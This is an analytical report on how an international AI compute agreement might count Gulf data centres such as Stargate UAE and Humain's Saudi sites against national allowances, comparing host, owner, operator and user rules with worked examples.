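# Whose compute is it? Counting Gulf AI data centres in an international AI agreement

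## Why would an AI agreement need to decide whose compute a data centre is?

Stargate UAE is a cluster of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt. The first 200 megawatts were due before the end of 2026, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), though it was unclear in October how far the work had got. The chips are on Emirati land, and G42, an Emirati technology company, is building the site with several partners. Two of those partners are American. Oracle, which sells cloud computing, helps to run the site, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses it for its models.

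No treaty currently requires governments to say which country this computing power belongs to. If an international agreement limited each state's AI computing power, the same chips could count towards the limit of either the United Arab Emirates or the United States, and negotiators would need a rule for choosing between them.

No such agreement exists. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Donald Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The leaders also reached an understanding on keeping humans involved in military AI decisions, but it appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported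 that the two governments' "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was due to meet by November, but the experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected at most a system for the governments to notify each other of AI incidents.

### Host, owner, operator and user

In this section, compute means the computing power of specialised AI chips. A state or company can be connected to it as host, owner, operator or user. The host is the state where the chips are located, here the UAE. The owner is the company or fund that holds title to the chips. It may not own the building that houses them, so building the data centre does not by itself make G42 the owner. The operator runs the data centre or the cloud service on it. The user runs its AI workloads on the chips, usually as a tenant, as OpenAI would in Abu Dhabi.

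Of these, only the host is a state. Owners, operators and users are mostly companies, and an agreement between states would also have to say which state a company belongs to. A company can be registered in one country, with its headquarters in another and its main investors in a third.

A state's allowance is the amount of compute that an agreement lets it have or use. The counting rule determines which state's allowance a data centre or workload counts against. The parties are the states that have joined the agreement, and the verifier is the agency or group of inspectors that checks what the parties declare.

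An allowance can be a stock limit, which applies to installed chips, or a flow limit, which applies to the computation chips do over a period. Because chips differ in speed, the usual unit for stock is the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia data-centre chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Flow is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One H100 at full speed for a year would do about 3 × 10²² FLOP (989 trillion operations a second times 31.5 million seconds). Real workloads run well below full speed, and Scher and colleagues assume 50% in one of their cost estimates.

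The choice between stock and flow affects which counting rules are practical. An idle chip counts against a stock limit but uses none of a flow limit. A chip normally has one owner at a time, but dozens of tenants may use it in a year. Counting by user requires someone to meter the work and divide it among tenants, so it fits a flow limit more easily, while counting by host or owner fits a stock limit. This is an inference from the definitions and has not been tested in any draft agreement.

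### When the counting rule matters

A training run is the computation that sets or adjusts an AI model's parameters. If an agreement bans every training run above a certain size, a run over that limit is illegal in Abu Dhabi, in Texas and everywhere else the agreement applies, whoever owns the chips. It still helps to know which government must report the run and which must stop it, but the answer cannot make a forbidden run lawful.

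Under national allowances, by contrast, whether a country exceeds its limit can depend on whose compute a site counts as, even if the chips and what runs on them stay the same. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. On that ratio, the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would hold about 200,000, and more with newer chips, which do more work per watt. As an invented example, the UAE might have an allowance of 100,000 H100-equivalents and the United States one of 10 million. If the site counts against its host, the UAE is at twice its allowance. If it counts against the user's home state, and the user is American, it takes up 2% of the American allowance and none of the UAE's.

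Mistakes in attribution also matter more under allowances. If two governments declare the same site under a uniform limit, they create some duplicate paperwork, and the verifier can match the serial numbers. Under allowances, the same chips would count against both governments' allowances. If each government leaves the site for the other to declare, the chips count against neither allowance, and both governments have a reason not to correct the omission.

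### What the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft provides

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft treaty shows how the problem comes up in actual clauses. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller runs without permission. For models that already exist when the agreement starts, it would cap further training at 10²³ FLOP.

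These limits are low compared with what a modern campus can compute. A site with 200,000 H100-equivalents, running at half its full speed, would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours.

Article IV contains the training limits. Each party promises not to exceed them or let "any entity within its jurisdiction" exceed them, and it must report monitored runs in advance to the coalition's technical body. Article II defines twenty terms but does not define jurisdiction. If OpenAI trained a model in Abu Dhabi, the United States could treat the company as an entity within its jurisdiction because OpenAI is American, and the UAE could do the same because OpenAI would be doing business on Emirati territory.

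Under Article V, which covers chips, each party must ensure that every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents "within their jurisdiction" is in a declared facility open to inspection. It must submit a register of its clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. Both governments could again claim the Abu Dhabi site, although here the surrounding provisions point towards the host. Parties must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the "sending and receiving" parties coordinate international transfers, which makes most sense if chips count as the host country's. A natural reading is that Article V follows location while Article IV follows the company doing the training, though the drafters do not say so.

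The register would not be enough for every counting rule. Its compulsory entries are location, chip type, quantity, identifiers such as serial numbers, and the links between chips. Owner, operator and tenant are not among them. That is a curious gap, since ownership is at present easier to trace than location: Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of some 20.2 million AI chips worldwide to an owning company, but has identified the facilities that house only 15% of them. (Its search for facilities covered only large ones.)

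Article I complicates matters further because it obliges parties to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions", which suggests that jurisdiction reaches further than borders. It also provides that only parties may "own or operate" chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Companies own most chips, so someone must decide which companies count as belonging to a party. If the UAE stayed outside the agreement and an American firm both owned and operated the chips in Abu Dhabi, the ownership test would seem to let the site keep operating, but inspectors would still need permission from the UAE, which would have made no commitment to admit them. Scher and colleagues propose a separate inspection arrangement for Taiwan, whose status raises a related difficulty, and a host outside the agreement could accept something similar.

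This ambiguity does limited damage in the draft because Articles I to V contain no national allowance, so nobody gains room for a larger run by assigning it to another country. A party that discovers a run above the limits, by whatever means, must also report it and halt it. In a treaty with national allowances, the same phrase would leave open which country's allowance a data centre counts against.

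### The other drafts

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four contain numerical thresholds: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. The other four focus on verification methods and leave the thresholds open.

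| Draft | Training run banned above | Training run licensed or monitored above | Computing speed banned above | Computing speed licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | none given | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (about 100) |
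| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second (about 100,000 H100-equivalents) | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (about 1,000) |

The conversions into H100-equivalents for Miotti and Aguirre are simple division by 989 trillion.

The limits on training runs are uniform, like those of Scher and colleagues, but higher in the other three cases. Koopmanschap and Barten give the size of the limits on computing speed but don't state whether they apply to a site, a company or a state. A limit on each site would need no counting rule, because a site that exceeded it would be in breach whoever owned it. A limit on each company would require inspectors to add up that company's sites around the world and decide whether rented chips count towards the owner's total or the renter's. Only a limit on each state would raise the full problem of deciding which state a data centre's compute belongs to.

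The thresholds are probably too low to be limits on states. At 10 megawatts for every 10,000 H100-equivalents, Miotti's ban would begin at about 10 megawatts and Aguirre's at about 100. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide were already above 10 megawatts. As national totals, these ceilings would limit a country to the capacity of one data centre, and not a very large one by current standards. They look much more like limits on a single site or AI system. The first phase in Abu Dhabi would still exceed both if it counted as one site.

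The comparison lists no national allowance among its thresholds or among the broad categories into which Koopmanschap and Barten sort the eight proposals' policies. Because the categories are so broad, one of the drafts could still contain such a clause, so this is decent but not conclusive evidence that none does. The closest policy is a cap on chip production, which they find in the drafts by Al Ramiah and by Scher. A production cap does not divide chips among countries, but it makes them scarce, and governments would then want to know how many they could have.

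Some of the policies would still require information about users. The Al Ramiah and Miotti drafts would make compute providers check who their customers are, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict access to cloud computing for states outside the agreement. A verifier under those provisions would already need to look at a data centre's tenants as well as its owner. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and warn that legal and sovereignty problems may become obstacles before the technical limits do.

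### Territory, nationality and control

More than one state can have "jurisdiction" over the same activity because, in ordinary international practice, states claim authority on two main bases, territory and nationality. A state makes the law for people, companies and property within its borders, including foreign ones. It can also make rules for its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. The UAE can therefore have a valid claim to authority over everything on the Abu Dhabi site while the United States has one over what OpenAI and Oracle do there.

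Nationality is the less certain of the two for companies. States may look at where a company is registered, where it has its headquarters or who controls it, and these tests can give different results. A subsidiary that an American company registers in Abu Dhabi is Emirati by registration but arguably American by headquarters and control.

Governments already combine territory and nationality when they regulate chips. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need a licence, but companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, according to a summary by a news aggregator,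 HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule uses the chips' destination and the company's headquarters to keep out a particular group of users. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

A state can claim jurisdiction over a data centre without having control of it, meaning the practical ability to see what the chips are doing and to stop them. A state can generally make rules for its companies abroad, but it cannot send officials onto another state's territory to enforce them without that state's consent. Trump said on 20 November that the United States would not allow its companies to build data centres outside the country, KJZZ reported. If that became law, Washington could penalise an American company at home for its part in an Emirati project, but the chips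 already in Abu Dhabi would stay there, connected to an Emirati power supply.

Control is also divided within the site. The host can cut off the electricity and decides whether inspectors may enter. The operator can shut down the machines from inside. Koopmanschap and Barten count on this as a last resort, because the operator can cut power to all the chips from a single point if they are in one facility. The user knows what the workload is for and can end it, but has no say over what the next tenant runs. If a treaty counted OpenAI's work in Abu Dhabi against the United States, the United States would be answerable for compute it could not inspect or switch off without Emirati help. It could only order an American company to stop using it.

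## Who builds, owns, operates and rents the Gulf campuses?

A verifier would need to know who builds, owns, operates and rents a Gulf data centre before it could apply any counting rule to it. Companies in the region readily announce who is building a site and usually name at least one tenant. They say much less about who legally owns the chips, and they use "operate" for two different jobs.

### Stargate UAE

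Six companies launched Stargate UAE in May 2025. G42 would build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, according to the announcement on UAE president Mohamed bin Zayed's website, *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025). Nvidia would supply its GB300 systems, and Cisco would provide security and network connections. The sixth partner was SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, but the partners did not say what it would do.

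OpenAI is therefore one of the site's operators. The research group Epoch AI also lists it as the only user in *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in its data centre directory.

The partners did not say who would own the chips. Epoch AI lists G42 as the "likely" owner, but also notes that reported export agreements would let "G42 and/or Oracle" acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The land is Emirati in either case, but the chips would belong to an Emirati company if G42 holds title and to an American one if Oracle does.

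Export permissions don't show who owns the chips. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department cleared G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American firms, including OpenAI and Oracle, to receive advanced chips in the UAE without individual licences, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). Any of these companies could be the buyer. In May the UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said that a first batch of advanced chips had reached the country, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE as nation commits* (2026), but he did not say who owned them.

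Even if G42 owns the chips, someone would have to decide which state G42 belongs to. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan controls the company, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. He is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Microsoft has a $1.5 billion stake in G42 and a seat on its board, according to Techzine's *Microsoft expands AI cloud with billions in Gulf region*. A test based on control would count G42 as Emirati despite Microsoft's stake.

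The operator is less clear than the launch announcement suggests. Within G42, the subsidiary Khazna Data Centers builds the physical sites and Core42 runs the group's cloud and AI services, according to Khaleej Times' *'Build it and they will come'* (2026). But Khazna also runs its sites after building them. Its chief commercial officer, Greg Jasmin, insisted in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that Khazna's own team operates its data centres and that nobody else takes responsibility for them. The team has grown from 20 people to more than 230 in under a year, and it monitors energy, cooling, equipment and security.

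Jasmin was speaking about Khazna's sites in general, so Stargate UAE could be an exception. More probably, he and the launch partners mean different things by "operate", and Khazna would run the power and cooling while Oracle and OpenAI would run the computers. This is an inference, because the companies have not published how they divide the work.

### Whether the first phase has opened

The first 200 megawatts consist of two 100-megawatt buildings. In February 2026 the contractor ALEC Holdings told the Dubai stock market that the structures were up and that mechanical and electrical work was well under way, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate Data* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), a promotional article from June, gave the third quarter of 2026 as the completion date. In August Jasmin promised only that Khazna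 would hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year.

On 18 November Epoch AI listed the site as under construction, with no working compute, but its newest satellite image dates from November 2025, so the listing may be out of date. Epoch AI expects both buildings to be running by December 2026, based partly on a comparison with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate. A year ago the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman but were going up faster. The Ajman project has slipped by more than a year and is now due in December. The first phase in Abu Dhabi had probably not opened by mid-November, though a handover before the new year is still plausible.

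Epoch AI projects that both buildings together will hold about 253,000 H100-equivalents once full, somewhat more than the 200,000 implied by Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio. It projects about 2.02 million for the whole gigawatt, around January 2028. That would be eight times the compute for five times the power, presumably because the later buildings would get newer chips.

The 2028 date is much less certain than the first. The full gigawatt needs eight more buildings, and Epoch AI saw no clear sign of them in its November 2025 image. If all eight had started in December 2025 and gone up as fast as the first two, the site would reach a gigawatt in the third quarter of 2027, but Epoch AI considers a staggered schedule more realistic.

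The unit is also a small problem. Epoch AI reports the site's speed in 8-bit operations, while the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines an H100-equivalent in 16-bit operations. An H100 counts as one chip under both definitions, but a chip that is unusually good at 8-bit work would count for more under Epoch AI's definition, so negotiators couldn't copy its totals into a treaty without adjusting them.

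### The wider campus and the Iranian attacks

Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of the UAE-US AI Campus, which has a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The original plan put the whole campus on one site of about 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi. The other four gigawatts are still only planned, according to Zanon, and it is not known who will own the chips or rent the capacity.

The war with Iran may end the plan for a single site. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, Reuters reported. Six months later Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of its UAE zones, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had hit the Bahraini site because it helped supply intelligence to the US military. They treated the data centre as American,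 although it stood on Bahraini land, because of who owned it and whom they believed it served.

None of these accounts describes an attack on Stargate UAE, but Iran's armed forces named it as a potential target in an April video that included a map. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

In September Reuters reported, citing six anonymous sources, that the UAE was quietly revising the campus plan. Four of them said the project would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering air defences and underground construction, and two sources said facilities with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains. The first phase would stay where it is, with some added protection. G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and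 that its details were under continuous review, a reply compatible with the report. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final decision.

If a campus were dispersed, a verifier would have more facilities to find and visit, and each might have a different owner and tenant. Large training runs work best when the chips are close together, as Zanon points out, so the UAE would have a reason to keep at least some big clusters intact.

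### Microsoft's capacity in the UAE

Microsoft's existing data centres in the UAE are the simplest case in the Gulf, because one American company seems to own the chips, run them and sell the computing time, and only the host is Emirati.

The number of chips is less certain. According to Techzine, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that earlier export licences had let the company build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE, and that an approval in September 2025 covered another 60,400. The total is 81,900, but Techzine also relays another outlet's report that gives this figure in H100s, a newer and faster chip. Smith's version is the better guide because the figures come from him. An A100 does about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly a third of an H100's speed, so if his unit is right, Microsoft's total is about 26,000 H100-equivalents and the other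 report overstates it threefold. Microsoft planned to install the new chips within months, but it is unclear whether all of them are now running.

Microsoft is also getting capacity from G42. In November 2025 the two companies announced another 200 megawatts through Khazna, due to start coming online before the end of 2026, according to their press release on Zawya. Khazna will build and operate the new capacity, according to the joint statement reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft, G42 Announce Major UAE Data Centre Expansion*.

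This project appears to be separate from the first phase of Stargate UAE, although Khazna is building both, each has a capacity of 200 megawatts, and they have the same deadline. The new capacity is part of Microsoft's $15.2 billion investment in the UAE, which does not include Stargate, according to Techzine.

In August Jasmin told Khaleej Times that Khazna had about 300 megawatts running in the UAE and almost 370 under construction or in final testing. The second figure is less than the 400 megawatts that two 200-megawatt projects would need. Perhaps part of Microsoft's capacity was already running, or Khazna had not yet started building all of it. Jasmin did not break the figure down by customer. A verifier who relied on company statements like these could miss or double-count tens of megawatts.

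Microsoft probably owns the chips that will go into the Khazna buildings. It obtains export licences in its own name, and in Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* (2025), Smith stressed that Microsoft was spending its own money in the country, not raising money there. Neither fact proves that it owns the chips. If it does, an Emirati company will operate buildings that house Microsoft's chips, while at Stargate UAE two American companies may operate chips that an Emirati company owns.

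### Humain and the Saudi sites

Saudi Arabia has put most of its AI construction into Humain, a company it launched in May 2025 with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, holds 51% of Humain. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, completed its purchase of the other 49% on 1 November 2026 through a wholly owned subsidiary, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). Humain would therefore count as Saudi under a test based on control. Aramco is also contributing some of its computing assets, which may include chips, but there is no published list.

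Humain's targets far exceed the hardware it has. It aims for 1.7 gigawatts in 2027, 3 by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW as it grows its* (2026). Its latest agreement with Nvidia, from October 2026, covers up to 84 megawatts, about 5% of the 2027 target.

That agreement involves about 27,000 graphics processing units, or GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) divides them into three blocks. The first, of 14 megawatts, is for Humain's own cloud service, Humain Cloud, and installation was to begin in the last quarter of 2026. The second, of 50 megawatts, would serve a single American client, whom Humain has not named, from June 2027. The third, of 20 megawatts, would go to Humain Cloud soon afterwards. The last two blocks still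 depend on final agreements.

More than half of this capacity would therefore have an American user, but nobody outside the deal can say which one. Humain or the client would have to disclose the name, at least to the verifier, before the capacity could be counted by user.

The evidence of who buys the chips is better for Humain than for Stargate UAE. In November 2026 the Saudi National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to 1.1 billion riyals (about $290 million) to buy and install GPUs that draw about 25 megawatts, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. A borrower that buys chips normally owns them, even if the lender can seize them after a default.

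The loan probably covers only part of the cost. It works out at about $12 million a megawatt, whereas Epoch AI estimates that the first phase of Stargate UAE will cost about $38 million a megawatt, including buildings. Other investors may be paying for the rest, and some could end up as legal owners. Humain plans a separate fund to finance GPUs and other computing equipment, according to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026). If that fund bought the chips and leased them to Humain, the fund would own them, and its investors might not all be Saudi.

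At Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea coast, Humain is developing a site with DataVolt, a digital infrastructure company that will own and operate it. Nebius, an AI cloud company based in the Netherlands, has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 of the first 100 megawatts. Nebius expects to install Nvidia-powered equipment there and serve its own customers around the world, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*.

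Nebius may therefore own the chips while DataVolt owns the building. Nebius would be both DataVolt's tenant and the cloud operator for customers who could be anywhere. A treaty that counted compute by user would have to decide whether the user is Nebius or each of its customers.

Nebius's capacity would arrive in stages from late 2027, while CNA's *Saudi AI firms Humain, DataVolt partner for data center on kingdom's Red* gives 2028 as the date for the facility. The first 100 megawatts are part of a planned 360-megawatt first phase, and the campus might eventually reach 1.5 gigawatts.

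Two other Humain projects have reached the building stage. One is a data centre in Riyadh for Humain and Center3, a subsidiary of the telecoms company stc. For the other, Al Moammar Information Systems has a contract to build 250 megawatts for 8.8 billion riyals. EnterpriseAM names the contractors for both but not the future users, and it does not say how Humain and Center3 will divide ownership of the Riyadh site.

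Humain also announced arrangements with xAI, Amazon Web Services, AMD and Cisco in 2025. AMD and Cisco are mainly equipment suppliers, while xAI and Amazon could rent or run capacity. In October 2026 EnterpriseAM described Nebius as the first international anchor customer Humain had named, which suggests that neither xAI nor Amazon had made a comparable commitment by then. It is unclear who would own the chips under these arrangements.

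### The roles at each site

A cell in the table is "confirmed" if a company or government involved has stated the point publicly, "reported" if the point rests on journalists' accounts or an outside estimate, and "unknown" if neither kind of source settles it. Confirmed plans may still change.

| Site | Land and building | Chip owner | Operator | User | Capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
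| Stargate UAE | Abu Dhabi, with G42 as builder (confirmed); title unknown | G42, "likely" (reported) | OpenAI and Oracle (confirmed); Khazna's role in the building unknown | OpenAI (reported) | 200 MW, then 1 GW (confirmed); 253,000, then 2.02 million H100-equivalents (reported) | Under construction on 18 November 2026 (reported) |
| Rest of the UAE-US AI Campus | One site near Abu Dhabi (confirmed), perhaps several across the UAE (reported); title unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Up to 4 GW (confirmed) | On paper (reported) |
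| Microsoft's own UAE data centres | Microsoft's buildings (reported); land title unknown | Microsoft (reported) | Microsoft (reported) | Microsoft and its cloud customers (reported) | 81,900 A100-equivalents, or about 26,000 H100-equivalents (reported) | Partly running (reported); delivery of the newest chips unknown |
| Khazna capacity for Microsoft | Khazna as builder (confirmed); title unknown | Unknown, probably Microsoft | Khazna (confirmed) | Microsoft (reported) | 200 MW (confirmed) | Due to start by the end of 2026 (confirmed); opening unknown |
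| Humain's Nvidia systems | Saudi Arabia (confirmed); exact sites unknown | Unknown, probably Humain | Humain Cloud for 34 MW (reported); unknown for 50 MW | Humain Cloud customers and an unnamed US client (confirmed) | Up to 84 MW, about 27,000 GPUs (confirmed) | First 14 MW due in late 2026; the rest awaits final agreements (confirmed) |
| Oxagon | DataVolt as site owner (confirmed); land title unknown | Unknown, perhaps Nebius for its share | DataVolt for the site (confirmed) | Nebius for up to 50 MW, preliminary (confirmed); otherwise unknown | First 100 MW of a planned 360 (confirmed) | Under construction; due in late 2027 or 2028 (confirmed) |
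| Riyadh, with Center3 | For Humain and Center3 (reported); title unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Contract for the first phase in place (reported) |
| Humain's 250 MW contract | Al Moammar as builder (reported); title unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 250 MW (reported) | Contract under way (reported) |

None of the eight campuses has a confirmed chip owner. Three have a confirmed operator, if one accepts the companies' own use of that term.

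### Title, leases and local customers

A purchase contract or a lender's security agreement would show who owns the chips at Stargate UAE, but the partners disclosed neither at the launch. G42 and OpenAI told Reuters only that work was going well. Ownership could also be split, as Epoch AI's "and/or" allows, with G42 buying the chips for one building and Oracle buying those for the next.

The lease terms matter almost as much. Jasmin told Khaleej Times that Khazna had already leased the nearly 700 megawatts it expects to have running in the UAE by late 2027, but he did not name the tenants or say how long their leases run. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI might rent whole buildings for many years, which would give it nearly as much control over the chips as an owner has, or it might buy computing time from Oracle as one of several customers. The launch announcement is consistent with either arrangement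 and does not cover whether OpenAI may pass unused capacity on to someone else.

The share for local customers is equally vague. Khaleej Times reports that, under G42's plans, domestic demand will absorb "a portion" of the five-gigawatt campus's output and the rest will be available for export, but it gives no figure. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said at the launch that the platform would let every Emirati government agency and commercial institution connect its data to advanced AI models. Otaiba has spoken of serving roughly half the world's population from Abu Dhabi. These statements describe whom the site could reach, and none commits the partners to reserving chips for anyone.

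Even a published percentage could mislead. If an Emirati ministry used ChatGPT and the answers came from chips in Abu Dhabi, the ministry would be OpenAI's customer, but OpenAI would still be the tenant. The site could then have many local customers but no local tenants. Humain's figures have a similar weakness. Of the 84 megawatts in its Nvidia agreement, 34 are for Humain Cloud, which will sell to customers abroad as well as to Saudi companies and government bodies.

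## How much would each rule move the national totals, and who would gain?

The partners in Stargate UAE have not disclosed who legally owns the chips or what share of the customers are local. Under some counting rules, those two facts would decide which country has to fit two million H100-equivalents within its limit.

In a hypothetical agreement, the United States is allowed a stock of 10 million H100-equivalents and the UAE 1 million. The Abu Dhabi site has reached 2.02 million, Epoch AI's projection for its full gigawatt. G42 owns all the chips, Oracle operates them and OpenAI is the only user. The allowances are invented, and the roles are simplified. For scale, OpenAI's total computing capacity at the end of 2025 was about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

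### One site under four rules

The table counts this site alone and ignores everything else the two countries have.

| Counting rule | Counted against the UAE | Share of UAE allowance | Counted against the US | Share of US allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 2.02 million | 202% | 0 | 0% |
| Owner | 2.02 million | 202% | 0 | 0% |
| Operator | 0 | 0% | 2.02 million | 20% |
| User, OpenAI alone | 0 | 0% | 2.02 million | 20% |
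| User, with 20% local use | 404,000 | 40% | 1.616 million | 16% |

Under the host or owner rule, the UAE would have to switch off or send away 1.02 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than half the site. Under the operator rule, or the user rule with OpenAI alone, it would not have to remove anything and would keep its whole allowance for other data centres, while the United States would give up a fifth of its own allowance.

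In the last row, Emirati customers use 20% of the capacity and OpenAI uses the rest. This split affects the count only under the user rule, because the location, title and operator stay the same whoever the customers are. Local use could rise to just under half of the site's capacity before the UAE reached its limit.

The owner rule can also split a site's chips between countries. If G42 bought half the chips and Oracle the other half, the UAE and US totals would each rise by 1.01 million, and the UAE would be just over its limit.

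### From installed chips to work done

To apply a flow limit, a verifier needs to know how much computation the site does in a year:

1. 2.02 million H100-equivalents × 989 trillion operations a second ≈ 2.0 × 10²¹ FLOP per second.
2. 2.0 × 10²¹ FLOP per second × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year at full speed.
3. 6.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP × 40% ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year.

The 40% is the assumed utilisation, meaning the share of their theoretical top speed that the chips achieve on average over the year.

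Negotiators would also have to convert the allowances into FLOP a year, and the utilisation rate they assume could matter as much to the UAE as the counting rule. If they assume 40%, the UAE's allowance of 1 million H100-equivalents becomes about 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year. Under the host rule, the site would use twice that, the same ratio as under the stock limit. If they assume 100%, the allowance becomes 3.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year, and the UAE would comply because the site, with the same chips and workload, would use only 81% of it.

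If half the chips in Abu Dhabi sat idle all year, the stock would still be 2.02 million H100-equivalents, but the year's computation would fall to about 1.26 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A flow limit restricts what a state actually does with its chips, while a stock limit restricts what it could do with them, including idle chips that can be switched back on at short notice.

According to Epoch AI, large AI data centres draw on average 60–80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Power draw isn't the same as utilisation, because a chip that is switched on can spend much of its time waiting for data. A stock limit would count chips under repair against the allowance, and a host might reasonably object.

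A yearly flow limit lets a state use its whole budget quickly. At 40% utilisation, the site would use up the UAE's budget of 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about six months. In about 15 days it would pass 10²⁷ FLOP, the size above which the drafts by Miotti and Aguirre would ban a training run. A national flow limit would therefore need a separate limit on single runs, or frequent reporting, to catch a large run before it finished.

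### Counting dates

The total for a growing site depends heavily on the day of the count. Suppose the Abu Dhabi site grew evenly during 2027, from the 253,000 H100-equivalents of its first phase to the full 2.02 million. Under the host rule, a count on 1 January would put the UAE at 25% of its allowance, and a count on 31 December would put it at 202%. The average for the year would be about 1.14 million, or 114%, and the site would have passed the limit in early June.

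A single counting date is easier to inspect but gives builders a reason to finish data centres the day after. A yearly average removes most of that incentive but requires continuous records and lets a state exceed its limit late in the year if it started the year well below the limit. At recent growth rates, the two methods give very different totals. World AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and has reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A country growing steadily at that rate would have a yearly average of about 58% of its year-end total.

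The agreement would also have to define when a chip starts to count. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The gap of 4 to 8 million is several times the UAE's allowance in the example. Counting chips on delivery would stop a state from lowering its total by leaving chips uninstalled until after the counting date, but the total would then include chips the state cannot use yet.

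### When states use different rules

If each government chose its own rule, the site's 2.02 million H100-equivalents could be left out of both national totals. Suppose the United States counted by host and the UAE by user. The United States would leave the site out because the chips are in the UAE, and the UAE would leave it out because OpenAI is American. Both governments could then honestly report that they were within their limits.

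That is about as much as China's entire AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, and puts that at roughly a third of the country's total. (The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.)

If Washington counts by user and Abu Dhabi by host, both governments count the site. Washington counts OpenAI's use and Abu Dhabi counts the chips on its land, so their totals add up to 4.04 million H100-equivalents, twice the site's actual 2.02 million. With 20% local use, the overlap shrinks to 1.616 million. If Washington instead counts by host and Abu Dhabi by user, with the same 20% local use, Abu Dhabi would declare 404,000 and nobody would declare the other 1.616 million.

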